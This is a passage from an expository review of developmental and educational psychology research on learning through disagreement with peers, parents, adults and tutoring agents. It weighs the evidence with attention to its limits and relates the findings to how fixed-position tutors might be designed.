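None of this shows that children learn more from talking to peers. In the 1992 study, Kruger tested whether they do with 48 girls, mean age 8.6, from Girl Scout troops around Atlanta. Each girl named a friend who was willing to take part, and each girl's mother also volunteered. Kruger then randomly assigned one of the two as the girl's partner, which produced 24 pairs of friends and 24 mother-daughter pairs.

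The experiment took place in a single visit to the girl's home. An experimenter first interviewed the girl alone about a dilemma involving fairness and sharing. The girl and her partner then heard two more dilemmas. For each, the experimenter told them to consider competing solutions until they agreed on the best one, then left the room. Finally, the experimenter interviewed the girl alone about a new dilemma.

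Kruger scored the girls' reasons rather than their solutions. Coders divided each interview into pieces of reasoning and matched each piece to a level in psychologist William Damon's developmental sequence. A piece at the lowest level Kruger scored, such as sharing with Sally because she is a girl, earned 10 points, and each higher level earned 10 more, up to 50. A girl's score was the average across all her pieces of reasoning.

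| Partner | Mean score before discussion | Mean score after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 32.77 | 35.34 |
| Mother | 31.97 | 32.46 |

The gap after the discussions was 2.88 points, or a bit less than a third of a level. The effect size was about 0.6, which is large for a single conversation, but the evidence is fairly weak. Kruger used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and got p = 0.025. The more usual two-tailed test would give a p-value just under the conventional cutoff of 0.05. The girls paired with friends had also started 0.8 points ahead, so part of the gap may not come from the discussions.

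Transacts made up 21% of the girls' turns with friends and 16% with mothers, which was not a significant difference. But statements about the partner's idea made up 12% of the girls' turns with friends and only 3% with mothers. The mothers asked about their daughters' ideas, and the daughters explained them.

### Which conversations with mothers helped?

Some mothers and daughters did talk more like friends, and Kruger checked whether those girls reasoned better afterwards. The analysis combined both partners' transacts into styles of discussion. In the egalitarian style, each partner makes statements about the other's ideas. In the Socratic style, the partner asks about the girl's ideas and the girl explains them.

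Among the mother-daughter pairs, girls tended to get higher reasoning scores afterwards the more they and their mothers criticised and built on each other's ideas (the egalitarian style, r = 0.597). How much a mother questioned her daughter (the Socratic style) was almost unrelated to the girl's later score (r = 0.023).

Students can't criticise an idea that the tutor hasn't stated, so half of the egalitarian style is impossible with a neutral tutor.

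The correlation should be treated with caution, however, because it comes from 24 pairs and Kruger defined the styles after seeing which transacts went with higher scores. Girls who already reasoned well may also have been readier to criticise their mothers. When Kruger controlled for the girls' scores before the discussion, the correlation fell to 0.442 but remained statistically significant. Among the friends, the egalitarian style didn't predict later reasoning (r = −0.139), even though they used it about twice as much. The girls who did best with a friend were those who asked the questions and got the friend to answer.

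Kruger concluded that the girls benefited from reasoning actively, whoever the partner was, but the figures for the mothers can also be read differently. When the same regression included the daughters' statements about their mothers' ideas and the mothers' own statements, only the mothers' statements contributed significantly. Perhaps a child benefits just as much when an adult takes her ideas seriously enough to criticise them. A tutor that never changes its mind could do that, as long as it engaged with what the student had argued.

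Kruger didn't measure whether either partner changed position. Each pair had to agree on a solution, so if they began with different ones, at least one of them must have changed position, but it could have been the girl, the mother or both. The experiment compares partners by status and style of talk, not by whether they can be persuaded. Experiments with a partner who is wrong or never gives way come closer to testing that. All the participants were girls and women, almost all of the girls were white, and the final interview came straight after the discussions, so the study doesn't show whether the benefit lasts or extends to other children.

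### Peers against adults in other subjects

Outside moral reasoning, peers seem to lose their advantage over adults. A 2020 meta-analysis by Harriet Tenenbaum and colleagues covered 71 samples and 7,103 children and adolescents aged 4 to 18. Those who worked with peers learned more than those in the comparison conditions, with an average effect size of 0.40, according to Clearing House Unterricht's *Alone, in pairs, or in groups* (2023), a summary for teachers. But most of the comparisons were with children who worked alone. Only ten studies compared peers with an adult partner, and Clearing House Unterricht's *Individual findings of the meta-analysis at a glance* (2023) gives their effect as −0.30, in favour of adults. The confidence interval runs from −0.70 to 0.10, so the data fit either a sizeable advantage for adults or a slight one for peers.

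The type of task may explain why Kruger's result differs. Barbara Radziszewska and Barbara Rogoff found in 1988 that children developed better planning skills with an adult than with a peer. Some plans are clearly better than others, and an adult can show a child why. With a dilemma about sharing, an adult has less expertise to pass on, and the child may gain more from having to defend a view. If so, Vygotsky's account would apply best to subjects like school mathematics, and Piaget's to contested questions. Kruger suggested that the task might matter but left the question open because the studies also used different methods.

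The meta-analysis also found that working with peers had an average effect of 0.61 in studies that told children to reach agreement, compared with 0.17 in studies that didn't. The two sets of studies may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that it helps when children have to resolve a disagreement rather than just state their opinions.

### Parents who draw children out

Piaget's view led many researchers to neglect parents. Berkowitz (1991) calls this neglect astonishing in *Talking Good* and reviews evidence that family discussion matters a good deal. In one of the main studies, Lawrence Walker and John Taylor recorded children aged 7 to 16 discussing moral problems with their parents, then measured the children's moral reasoning again two years later. Children advanced most when their parents were supportive, asked Socratic questions, and presented reasoning somewhat more advanced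 than the child's own. Conversations about a real problem from the child's life predicted progress better than those about invented dilemmas.

A later study by Walker, Karl Hennig and Tobias Krettenauer followed children for four years and included discussions with both parents and peers. *Disagreement, justification, and equitable moral judgments* (Li and Tomasello, 2022) reports that transacts were only weakly related to moral development in that study. Children developed more when their partners encouraged them and drew out or repeated their ideas. *Parenting Style and the Development of Moral Reasoning* describes two studies in which how parents interacted with their children also predicted how the children's reasoning developed.

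These findings seem to contradict Kruger's, since Socratic questions predicted progress over two years in Walker and Taylor's families but predicted nothing in Kruger's Atlanta study. This may be because Kruger measured the effect of only one short conversation, and acknowledged that Socratic dialogue might work better over a longer period. But the questions may not have caused the progress. Parents who ask good questions for years also do many other things that could help a child to reason, and a thoughtful child may prompt better questions. Berkowitz points to a few studies that avoid this problem by training parents to discuss moral issues more openly. Their children's moral reasoning developed faster as a result.

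So an adult can help a child to reason, even without arguing as an equal. The parents in these studies seem to share an interest in what the child thinks. Judging by the descriptions in Berkowitz and the later papers, none of the studies recorded whether parents ever changed their own minds.

### The Swiss trial

In the largest recent experiment, *Improving children's collective and individual moral reasoning through small-group discussions*, Gasser, Preisig and colleagues (2026) tried to change how children talk in ordinary classrooms. They studied 704 Swiss children with a mean age of 10.3, randomly assigning 21 classes to a programme of discussions about children's books and 20 to their usual language lessons.

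Teachers in the programme learned to hand control of the discussion to the children. The children had short lessons on how to ask open questions, give reasons, and build on or challenge what others said. They then met in small groups over the school year to discuss three or four books about children who exclude others. The teacher stayed with the group throughout, and sometimes played devil's advocate if the children moralised too quickly.

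At the start, middle and end of the year, every child read a new story in which loyalty to friends conflicted with fairness. In one, a boy has promised to show a newly arrived immigrant around at recess, but his friends want him for their soccer team. Each child wrote alone for ten minutes about what the main character should do, then discussed the story in a group. The table shows how much the average child's contributions to a 15-minute discussion changed over the year.

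| Type of contribution | Programme classes | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | +1.13 | +0.07 |
| Challenges | +0.34 | +0.03 |
| Building on a peer's idea | +2.82 | +0.21 |
| Claims without a reason | −1.72 | +0.12 |

The children had practised these ways of talking, so the improvement in discussion is not surprising. The essays are a better test, because the children wrote them alone, about a story they hadn't seen before. The share of essays that gave no justification fell from 62% to 35% in the programme classes and from 60% to 50% in the other classes. Children in the programme also gave moral reasons more often, such as fairness or the excluded child's feelings. The programme had no clear effect on how often they mentioned loyalty or the risk of losing friends, and by the end of the year only 11% of their essays weighed both kinds of reason.

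Some of the gain may have come from extra attention or from children learning which answers their teachers liked, since the other classes had no alternative programme. Gasser and colleagues also didn't test the children again after the school year ended. Still, their study is much stronger evidence than Kruger's that practice in discussion improves the reasoning children do alone.

The trial doesn't compare peers with adults, because a teacher led every group in both sets of classes. But it shows that children can learn to challenge and build on each other's ideas with an adult in the room, if the adult gives up some control. Gasser and colleagues counted the challenges but didn't track whether they changed anyone's mind.

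## Is disagreement enough when the partner never gives way?

A challenge might help a child to reason even if nobody changes their mind during the conversation. In the 1970s, psychologists in Geneva, including Willem Doise, Gabriel Mugny and Anne-Nelly Perret-Clermont, proposed that children make progress through socio-cognitive conflict, a clash between two people's answers to the same problem that prompts them to rethink it. They applied Piaget's ideas about disagreement between peers to problems with a correct answer. In some of their experiments, the child's partner was an adult who kept disagreeing whatever the child said.

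### Two sticks, two wrong answers

Many of these experiments used conservation tasks, which Piaget designed to find out whether a child understands that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. A task about length goes like this:

1. An adult lays two equal sticks side by side with their ends level, and the child agrees that they are the same length.
2. The adult slides one stick a little to the right.
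3. The adult asks whether the sticks are still the same length. A young child will often say that the stick the adult moved is now longer, because it sticks out on the right.

According to JoVE, a publisher of science videos, children between about 2 and 7 typically make this kind of mistake. Piaget thought they focused on what had changed and overlooked what had stayed the same.

Now suppose a partner looks at the other end and says the stick that stayed put is longer. This is wrong too, but the child can see that this stick does extend further on the left. To make sense of both observations, the child has to work out that whatever a stick gains at one end it loses at the other, so the lengths are still equal. In this way, two people can reach a right answer that neither knew beforehand. Students who insist on 1/3 and 1/2 in the two-children problem are in a similar position, since each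 is right about one way of finding the family.

Perret-Clermont (2022), in *Socio-cognitive conflict*, adds that the partners don't have to find the solution right away, as long as the disagreement puzzles them. In the usual experiment, a child takes a test alone, then works with a partner (or alone, in the control group), then takes two more tests alone, generally a week and a month later. The later tests help separate real progress from going along with the partner.

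That precaution matters because critics doubt that conservation tasks measure reasoning well. When an adult asks a child the same question twice, the child may conclude that the first answer was wrong. In *Revisiting the piagetian test of conservation of quantities of liquid*, Arcidiacono and Perret-Clermont (2009) propose that children's arguments in these tests depend on what the adult says as well as on how the child thinks.

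In *Social interaction and the development of cognitive operations* (1975), Doise, Mugny and Perret-Clermont found that pairs of children could solve a spatial problem that children of the same age couldn't solve alone. A later experiment, described by Quiamzade and Mugny in *Social influence dynamics in aptitude tasks* (2001), showed that working in pairs wasn't enough. Children aged 5 to 7 copied a model village in pairs. Those who saw it from the same side made the same mistake, didn't disagree, and made no progress. Those seated on opposite sides of the table made different mistakes, disagreed, and could later solve the problem alone.

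### An adult who always disagrees

Children often give way to adults without thinking. *Développement social de l'intelligence* (Mugny, 2008) recalls that Alfred Binet showed a century earlier that children will accept an adult's answer even when they know it's wrong. But Mugny thinks an adult can prevent this by challenging every answer the child gives, including any that agree with the adult.

Mugny, Levy and Doise described an experiment of this kind in *Conflit socio-cognitif et développement cognitif* (1978) and again, in Portuguese, in *Conflito sócio-cognitivo e desenvolvimento cognitivo* (1981). An adult arranged three toy houses near a lake, and the child had to build the same village on another table, with each house in the same position relative to a man walking out of the lake. In the difficult problems, the lake on the child's table faced the other way, so the child had to swap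 left with right and front with back. The researchers chose 72 children aged about 5 and 6 who had completely ignored the lake in a first test.

After the child built a village, the adult built one too. Depending on the group, the adult's village was correct, partly correct (only one of the two reversals), worse than the child's, or nonsensical. The adult then asked which village was better and why. If the child preferred their own, the adult defended the other one. If the child preferred the adult's, the adult questioned it with remarks like "I could be wrong too". The adult never explained how to solve the problem, and stopped when the child seemed stuck or the disagreement became too much.

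| Adult's village | Children who improved straight afterwards | Children who had improved about two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| None (child worked alone) | 3 of 14 | 3 of 11 |
| Correct | 12 of 14 | 11 of 13 |
| Partly correct | 8 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Worse than the child's | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Nonsensical | 2 of 15 | 2 of 11 |

The children who saw a worse village can't have improved by copying it. Several of them later built a fully correct one, but only one child in the partly correct group did. Mugny and colleagues suspect that children who saw a partly correct village settled for it. The nonsensical village didn't help at all, so disagreement helps only if the child can find some sense in the other answer.

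These groups were small. Two weeks later, the children who had faced a worse village no longer had a statistically significant advantage over those who had worked alone. In a follow-up with slightly younger children, a second session seemed to make the gains last. On the final test, 10 of the 14 children who had argued with the adult twice were above their starting level, compared with 6 of the 13 who had done so once.

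Quiamzade and Mugny describe a 1975–76 study of length conservation in which an adult worked with two groups of children. In one group, the adult gave the correct answer and explained how the two ends balance out. In the other, the adult always gave the opposite wrong answer to the child's. If the child then agreed, the adult switched to the answer the child had just abandoned. More children answered the practised task correctly if the adult had shown them the correct answer. But the children whom the adult had contradicted made the most progress on a related task with sticks of unequal length.

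The adults in these studies did not defend one position throughout. In the village experiment, the adult left the houses in place but stopped defending their placement as soon as the child agreed. In the length study, the adult changed sides only to keep the argument going. Neither adult gave way in response to a good reason from the child.

In another experiment by Mugny and Doise in Geneva, children who ignored the lake worked with a child who already knew how to solve the problem. The more advanced children were closer to a partner who never gives way. They were sure of themselves, took over, and imposed the right answer. Their partners saw a correct solution but didn't learn to produce one. When the adult presented a correct village and kept asking what the child thought of it, nearly every child improved. Both the adult and the advanced children had the correct answer, so the answer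 can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the children questioned by the adult still had something to do.

### Progress after the conversation

In the village experiment, 7 of the 15 children who faced a worse village improved while the adult was arguing with them, and 10 of the 15 once the adult had stopped. Research with older children also suggests that some of the improvement comes later, after the partner has gone.

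Christine Howe and colleagues tested 113 children aged 8 to 12 on their ideas about how objects move down a slope. They put the children into groups of four whose members had either similar or different ideas, and gave each group tasks that brought out those ideas. Later tests gave some support to the view that children learn most when their ideas differ. But there was little sign that children learned by adopting an answer the group had built together. Howe and colleagues describe the process as private conflict resolution, which began in the group discussion and continued long after it ended.

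In later work on children's science, Howe, Donna McWilliam and Gillian Cross (2005) examined gains that appear only after a delay. A test at the end of the session could miss much of this benefit. In a 2009 review, Howe argued that children can benefit from contradictions their group never resolves. If so, a child can learn from a disagreement even when the partner concedes nothing.

Children sometimes do adopt their partner's answers. In *Social interaction and conceptual change pave the way away from children's misconceptions*, de la Hera, Sigman and Calero (2019) interviewed 7-year-olds in Argentina about the Earth, including its shape and where on it people live. They formed 15 pairs, each with one better-informed child, and asked each pair to agree on a drawing. Another 12 children reviewed the same material alone.

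After a few minutes of discussion, the less informed children's average score rose from 0.53 to about 0.61. The better-informed children started at 0.72 and hardly changed, with no measurable gain. The children who had worked alone also hardly changed. So on average the better-informed children didn't move towards their partners' mistakes, and their partners still learned from them.

The less informed children's new answers often matched those their partner had given in the first interview. Most of the adopted answers were improvements, which de la Hera and colleagues take as a sign that the children were moving towards reasoned views. But children who simply copied a better-informed partner would also mostly improve. Researchers could test whether the children were weighing reasons by asking them to explain their new answers, or by pairing them with a partner who was confident but wrong.

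### Copying the expert

Quiamzade and Mugny's account of when people copy without thinking applies to what they call aptitude tasks, in which people believe that there is a right answer and that getting it wrong makes them look incompetent. When an expert disagrees with a student on such a task, the student may doubt both their answer and their ability. Adopting the expert's answer is a quick way to feel competent again. Once the two answers match, the student has no further reason to think about the problem.

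This happens, on their account, when the expert's competence feels like a threat. If it doesn't, the student may still imitate the expert, but will use the answer to work out how to solve the problem. If the partner seems no more competent than the student, copying looks risky. The student can't trust either answer and has to examine the problem.

To test part of this account, Maggi, Butera and Mugny (1996) ran an experiment in Geneva. Volunteers aged 13 to 55 took a test and received a made-up score of either 24 or 78 out of 100. They then estimated the lengths of 12 lines, which averaged 20 cm, after learning that another person had put the average at 9 cm. That person had supposedly also scored either 24 or 78. Finally, the volunteers had to draw an 8 cm line.

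The drawing tested whether people had absorbed the other person's idea of a centimetre or had only copied the estimates. Someone who calls a 20 cm line 9 cm must think a centimetre is about 2.2 cm long. A volunteer who fully accepted that idea would draw a line nearly 18 cm long when asked for 8 cm.

Low-scoring volunteers shortened their estimates considerably when the other person had a high score, but the lines they drew did not differ significantly from a control group's. Only low scorers who faced another low scorer drew significantly longer lines. They had apparently taken the other person's claim seriously enough to change their idea of a centimetre.

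It is unclear how far this result applies to school. The volunteers never talked to the other person, and the claim they absorbed was badly wrong, so those who thought about it most ended up with a worse idea of how long a centimetre is. The experiment tested whose claims people take in, not whether they learn to judge claims well. The other person also stuck to 9 cm in every condition, so the difference came from how competent that person seemed rather than from any willingness to reconsider.

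Pupils also expect teachers to know more than they do, which may make the comparison much less threatening. Quiamzade and Mugny accept this, and describe an experiment in which expertise did less harm than forcing students to compare themselves with the expert. Psychology students read research that contradicted their belief that an ideal group of friends has no leader. Some read that the author's dissertation had earned top marks, others that it had failed. Half the students then had to divide 100 points for competence between themselves and the author, so giving the author more points left fewer for themselves. The rest rated themselves and the author separately.

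Students were more willing to promote leadership among friends if the author had earned top marks, regardless of how the students had given out points. But when the author was successful and they had to divide the points, they went along with the conclusion without fully taking it in, changing their underlying picture of an ideal group less than when they could rate each person separately.

Another set of experiments comes closer to the kind of reasoning schools want to teach. Participants had to discover the rule behind a sequence such as 2, 4, 6. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" can try 8, 10, 12, which fits the guess, or 3, 5, 9, which doesn't. If 3, 5, 9 obeys the rule, the guess must be wrong. Most people try only sequences that fit their guess. Swiss students aged 18 to 20 tried more often to disprove a hypothesis when it came from a small minority of earlier participants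 than when it came from a large majority, particularly if the researchers said that several answers were possible. When the hypothesis came from a majority and students were told there was only one correct answer, they tended to adopt it and look for confirmation. Tutors that present themselves as having the one right answer might have a similar effect, although these experiments didn't involve tutors.

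A less commanding teacher is not always better. In a French-language review of this research, *Conflits et apprentissage. Régulation des conflits sociocognitifs et apprentissage*, Buchs, Darnon and colleagues report that new university students, and those who thought themselves less able, seemed to gain more from a lecturer with an authoritarian style. More advanced and more confident students did better with a democratic one.

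### Reasons or status

According to Buchs and colleagues, people can settle a disagreement by reasons, working out which answer fits the problem, or by status, working out who is more competent. A student who clings to 1/2 to avoid looking foolish has settled it by status. So has a student who accepts 1/3 because the tutor is usually right, though to an observer that student looks just like one who was persuaded.

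Arguing can be worse than not arguing when it becomes a contest over status. In an experiment by Monteil and Chambres (1990), people who disagreed with a partner did better if the partner affirmed their competence. If the partner questioned their competence, they did worse than people who worked alone. Céline Darnon and colleagues found that disagreement helped university students learn when the instructions emphasised understanding the material, but harmed their learning when the instructions emphasised showing their ability.

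The amount of disagreement may matter too. Bearison and colleagues (1986) found that children improved more than a control group only if they had five to eight conflicts with their partner, accompanied by explanations. It's hard to read much into exact numbers from one study, but constant contradiction is unlikely to be a good general method, and the adult in the village experiment had a rule for when to stop.

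Children can also pick up a partner's mistakes. Mugny and colleagues, surveying earlier work, describe one study in which children who understood conservation got worse after watching someone give wrong answers, but question how well it shows this. In most of the other studies they survey, the more advanced children neither improved nor got worse. Jonathan Tudge found that children solving balance beam problems could get worse after working with a less competent partner when nobody told them whether their predictions were right. The village experiment could hardly have detected such harm, because every child began at the lowest level on its scale. An adult who defends a wrong answer may do some good for a child who has no firm view, but could harm one who is unsure of a right answer.

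Some partners who know more than the child manage to keep the discussion on the problem. Charis Psaltis and Gerard Duveen found that less advanced children were more likely to progress if their partner checked what they had understood, for example by asking questions. Such a partner takes the child's reasons seriously but need not give up the correct answer.

Schools can also organise disagreement so that students have less to gain from winning. In David and Roger Johnson's "constructive controversy" method, groups of four split into pairs and argue for opposite positions. The pairs then swap sides, and the whole group writes a conclusion that everyone can accept. In the Johnsons' studies, students exchanged more information, were more curious and changed their attitudes more than in a debate with a winner. But the method combines so many elements that the benefit can't be credited to swapping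 sides alone.

### Does the partner have to give way?

On problems like these, children can learn from disagreement even when the partner never gives way. Children improved after arguing with an adult who had a worse answer and never accepted theirs, and 7-year-olds learned from better-informed classmates whose own views hardly changed. In Howe's groups, children seem to have made much of their progress after their partners had gone.

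No experiment described here compared two partners who differed only in whether a good argument could change their minds, so we can't conclude that a partner who never gives way is as good as one who sometimes does. The adult in the village experiment never gave way to an argument but said "I could be wrong too", which may have encouraged children to keep thinking when they would otherwise have deferred. If so, a partner who seems fallible helps even without ever revising anything. The researchers also judged progress by whether children solved the problem, and didn't check whether they had become better at telling a good objection from a bad one. A partner's response to their arguments seems more likely to matter for that skill than for solving the problem.

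Unlike a fixed-position tutor, the Geneva adult also didn't let the child end the disagreement by giving in. Once the child agreed, the adult began to question the answer they now shared. A student who tells a fixed-position tutor "OK, it's 1/3" will normally hear that this is correct, and can stop thinking there. A sycophantic tutor gives in to the student, who can then stop thinking without even changing their answer. Either kind of tutor could avoid this by asking for the student's reasons before accepting any agreement.

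## What do students gain from a partner who admits mistakes or learns?

In the Geneva experiments, an adult told children "I could be wrong too" but never conceded a point. A partner who admits a mistake, or visibly learns something, might help in ways that steady disagreement can't. Students may see that it is safe to be wrong, follow the reasoning while someone else corrects an error, or work harder because the partner depends on their explanations. Researchers have tested all three ideas, mostly with partners whose changes of mind were scripted.

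### Teachers who admit confusion

Psychologists define intellectual humility as recognising that one's knowledge is limited and that one's beliefs may be wrong. In *Teachers' intellectual humility benefits adolescents' interest and learning*, Porter, Leary and Cimpian (2026) studied teachers who express it by admitting when they are confused, ignorant or mistaken.

The researchers began with two pilot studies of 231 adults and adolescents, who considered a teacher's description of a hypothetical mathematics class. The teacher showed intellectual humility in some descriptions, only recommended it to students in others, and didn't mention it in the rest. People expected to be most interested in the class, and most comfortable admitting their own confusion, when the teacher showed humility. The effects were the same in two larger experiments with a total of 767 undergraduates. The researchers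 preregistered both experiments, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

The undergraduate experiments also suggested why the example works. Students felt more accepted by the teacher, felt they belonged more among their classmates, and were less inclined to believe that failure hurts learning. A student who suspects that 1/3 is an incomplete answer to the two-children problem, but can't yet say why, might be more willing to speak up in such a class, though feeling accepted doesn't make the student better at judging whether the suspicion is right.

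The final study followed 411 high-school students in their classes. Those who saw their teachers as more intellectually humble were more interested and engaged, and the benefits were largest for young women. Teachers' humility was linked to grades indirectly, since it predicted how willing students were to express humility themselves, and that willingness predicted changes in their grades. This pattern fits the idea that humble teachers help students learn, but students who are already doing well in a class may also view its teacher more kindly. As Dreger (2024) notes in *Admitting Your Ignorance Might Improve Others' Knowledge*, the causal finding is about college students.

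The teachers in this research admitted confusion and error, but there is no sign that students' arguments led them to do so. A fixed-position tutor could do much the same by truthfully telling students that experts have got the two-children problem wrong, while keeping its answer of 1/3 whatever the students said.

Interest and grades are also poor measures of whether students revise their own beliefs for good reasons. Porter and Valant (2026), in *Developing intellectual humility in middle and high school students*, measured this more closely by asking 961 high-school students to take a side on an issue such as school cellphone bans. The students then chose whether to open comments and research findings that supported or opposed their view, and could revise their answer at the end. Their scores on the task matched their scores on an established questionnaire on intellectual humility, but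 not on separate questionnaires on curiosity and creativity. Giving students this task before and after a term with a tutor would show more about the tutor's influence than asking whether they liked the class.

Porter and Valant also warn that a science teacher has to model humility without undermining real expertise. A tutor that adds "but I might be wrong" to every sentence doesn't help students work out when doubt is reasonable. The tutor would be more useful if it said that it is sure of the count of families and less sure how to read the question.

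### Children who struggle and improve

A partner can also set an example by getting things wrong at first and then improving. In 1985, Dale Schunk and Antoinette Hanson tested this with children learning subtraction. Some watched a video of a child who struggled before succeeding, and others watched a child who made no mistakes. The two videos worked equally well. The researchers suspected that these children had already succeeded enough at simpler subtraction to think "if that child can learn it, so can I" after watching either one.

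They therefore repeated the comparison with fractions, which the new participants had had little success with. Schunk, Hanson and Cox (1987), in *Peer-Model Attributes and Children's Achievement Behaviors*, recruited 80 children aged about 9 to 12 from classes for students behind in mathematics. Each child watched a 45-minute video in which a teacher explained how to add and subtract fractions and another child solved problems at the board.

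In one video, the child got everything right and said things like "I'm good at these". In the other, the child at first made mistakes, such as 1/4 + 2/4 = 3/8, and said "I'm not very good at these". The teacher responded to mistakes by giving a hint or pointing back to a worked problem. The child began to talk about concentrating and trying hard, made fewer mistakes, and ended up as fluent and confident as the child in the first video.

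All participants then had six 40-minute practice sessions. On a final test of 31 problems, those who had watched the struggling child got 13.8 right on average, compared with 8.6 for those who had watched the flawless one. They also completed more problems in practice, about 186 versus 159, without becoming less accurate.

A second experiment with another 80 children varied how many children appeared in the video.

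| Video | Average score out of 31 |
|---|---|
| One flawless child | 7.3 |
| Three flawless children | 12.3 |
| One struggling child | 12.7 |
| Three struggling children | 13.4 |

The last three scores don't differ significantly. Watching three children who never made a mistake helped about as much as watching one who made many, so seeing someone struggle isn't the only thing that helps. A participant can dismiss one flawless child as unusually clever, but three are harder to dismiss.

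Participants thought they were about as good at mathematics as the struggling child and worse than the flawless one, which may explain part of the benefit. But watching the three flawless children raised scores without making participants feel any more similar to them. The struggling child also demonstrated ways of coping with difficulty, and Schunk and colleagues say their experiments can't separate the effect of this from the effect of similarity. They suggest adding a child who uses the same coping techniques but learns quickly. Another difference between the videos is that only the struggling child showed a typical mistake and how to correct it.

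Much of this may not carry over to a language model tutor. Schunk and colleagues expected that children without a history of failure might gain more confidence from a flawless example, because watching someone struggle can make a task look hard. Students who know the tutor can do fractions may also not identify with it when it makes mistakes.

### Misconceptions on video

Perhaps students learn from seeing a mistake corrected, no matter who makes it. Muller, Bewes and colleagues tested this in *Saying the wrong thing* by randomly assigning first-year physics students at the University of Sydney to one of four online videos about Newton's first and second laws. All four contained the same correct physics.

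The shortest video was a plain lecture. An extended version added interesting facts that weren't on the test, which made it as long as the longest of the other videos. In the refutation video, a single speaker also described common misconceptions and explained why they were wrong. In the dialogue video, a student held those misconceptions and gradually gave them up while talking to a tutor.

One example was a juggler's ball. The student in the dialogue thinks the hand gives the ball an upward force, which fades until it exactly balances gravity at the top. The tutor asks why, if the forces are balanced there, the ball doesn't keep doing what it was doing. The student tries air resistance, rejects it, and admits to missing something. The tutor then asks whether a hand can push a ball that has already left it. In the refutation video, the speaker states the same misconception and replies that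 no upward force acts on the ball after it leaves the hand. People who imagine one are confusing velocity with force.

Students answered the same 26 multiple-choice questions before and after watching.

| Video | Length (minutes:seconds) | Average gain in marks |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 7:02 | 1.77 |
| Extended lecture | 11:22 | 2.41 |
| Refutation | 9:33 | 4.41 |
| Dialogue | 11:22 | 4.77 |

Students learned significantly more from either video with misconceptions than from either lecture. Compared with the short lecture, the effect sizes were 0.79 for the refutation video and 0.83 for the dialogue video. Length can't explain the difference, because students learned more from the refutation than from the extended lecture, which was longer.

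Muller and Sharma argue in *Tackling misconceptions in introductory physics using multimedia presentations* that misconceptions give students a false sense of knowing, so they put less effort into learning. A student who already believes in the fading upward force can hear a clear lecture about gravity and take it as confirmation. Hearing the misconception described and rejected makes this misunderstanding harder.

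Of the last two videos, the one in which a character revises a belief raised scores by only about a third of a mark more than the one in which a single speaker explains the mistake. This small difference is encouraging for a tutor that never changes its mind, because such a tutor can still explain a mistake well if its own position is correct.

The evidence has limits. Students watched the videos unsupervised, at home or on campus, and Muller and colleagues kept only 364 of the 678 participants after removing those who dropped out, rushed, watched more than one video or already scored above 95%. Students took the second test in the same online session, so the results don't show how long the gains last. The test's 26 questions also measured only understanding of forces and motion, so they couldn't show whether students learned anything about responding to objections by watching someone else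 do it well.

### Agents who disagree with each other

Sidney D'Mello, Blair Lehman, Arthur Graesser and colleagues had students join a discussion instead of watching one. In their experiments, a learner discusses flawed research with two animated characters, or agents, who contradict each other and ask the learner to decide who is right. The researchers expected the contradiction to confuse learners, who would then learn by working to resolve their confusion. In the original version, one agent was a tutor called Dr Williams and the other a fellow student called Chris.

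In *Impact of Agent Role on Confusion Induction and Learning*, Lehman and Graesser (2014) replaced the tutor with a second student, Mary. In a sample conversation, the agents and the learner discuss a study in which people who took a diet pill lost ten pounds in a month and people who took nothing lost no weight. Mary sees that the comparison group should have taken a dummy pill, while Chris, the other agent, thinks the two groups were the same in every other way. The learner sides with Mary, and Chris then claims that the comparison group needs no changes. Because neither agent revises its view, learners in this experiment watch and judge a disagreement but have no change of mind to imitate.

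Each of the 32 undergraduates had four conversations on different topics. Both agents were right in one conversation, both were wrong in another, and they disagreed in the other two. After the fourth round of questions in each conversation, the students read a text explaining the concept. Later they looked for flaws in studies they hadn't seen. The table shows how often they found the flaw in a study that closely resembled the one they had discussed, with conversations grouped by how much confusion the students reported.

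| What the agents said | Flaw found after less confusion | Flaw found after more confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 57% | 27% |
| Mary right, Chris wrong | 53% | 65% |
| Chris right, Mary wrong | 47% | 60% |
| Both wrong | 50% | 22% |

What the agents said made little difference to learners who weren't very confused. Learners who were did much better if the agents had disagreed than if both had been right. Lehman and Graesser conclude that a contradiction helps only if it confuses the learner.

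The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Much of the apparent benefit comes from the poor performance of confused learners when both agents were right. Only 27% of them found the flaw, which must be 3 out of 11 cases, given how 32 learners could divide between the two columns. Learners who were confused by a disagreement found the flaw about 60 to 65% of the time, only slightly more often than the 57% for learners who heard two correct agents and weren't confused. The test of whether the effect of disagreement depended on confusion also fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.067), and there was no reliable effect on studies that differed more from the ones discussed. The researchers could assign learners to hear a disagreement but couldn't assign them to be confused by it, so the learners who became confused may have been the ones who were paying attention.

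The earlier experiments with Dr Williams and Chris offer some support, since D'Mello and Graesser (2014) report the same pattern there in *Confusion*. Confused learners gained substantially more from contradictions than from agreement, even on some case studies radically different from those in the conversations, but learners who weren't confused gained nothing extra.

When a tutor agent and a student agent agreed on a wrong answer, learners chose the right one less often than they would have by guessing, but they did no worse than guessing when a second student agent replaced the tutor. These results come from two separate experiments, but they suggest that people are slower to doubt a mistake when a tutor endorses it.

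Confusion helps more when students resolve it. In another of D'Mello and Graesser's experiments, people read about devices such as doorbells and then tried to diagnose a fault. Those whose confusion rose and then eased did better on a comprehension test than those who stayed confused. In *Interventions to Regulate Confusion During Learning*, Lehman (2014) found that whether learners resolved their confusion depended on how much effort they put into working through the agents' contradiction. D'Mello and Graesser don't recommend deliberately confusing students who are struggling, unmotivated or likely to drop out, and they note that most of the research took place in laboratories.

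### Teaching Betty

In all these studies, the student learns from someone else's mistakes. A teachable agent is a computer character that knows nothing about a topic until the student teaches it. The best-known example is Betty's Brain, which Gautam Biswas at Vanderbilt University, Daniel Schwartz at Stanford University and their colleagues developed for school science.

Students teach Betty by drawing a causal map. Each box is a quantity, and each arrow shows that one quantity raises or lowers another. Suppose a student teaches Betty about a river:

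1. The student draws an arrow showing that fish lower the amount of oxygen in the water, and another showing that oxygen raises the number of insects.
2. The student asks Betty what happens to the insects if the number of fish goes up.
3. Betty follows the arrows. More fish means less oxygen, and less oxygen means fewer insects, so she answers that the number of insects will fall. In effect, she multiplies the signs along the path: −1 × +1 = −1.
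4. The student has Betty take a quiz. If an arrow is missing or points the wrong way, she gets questions wrong, and the student has to find the fault in the map and correct it.

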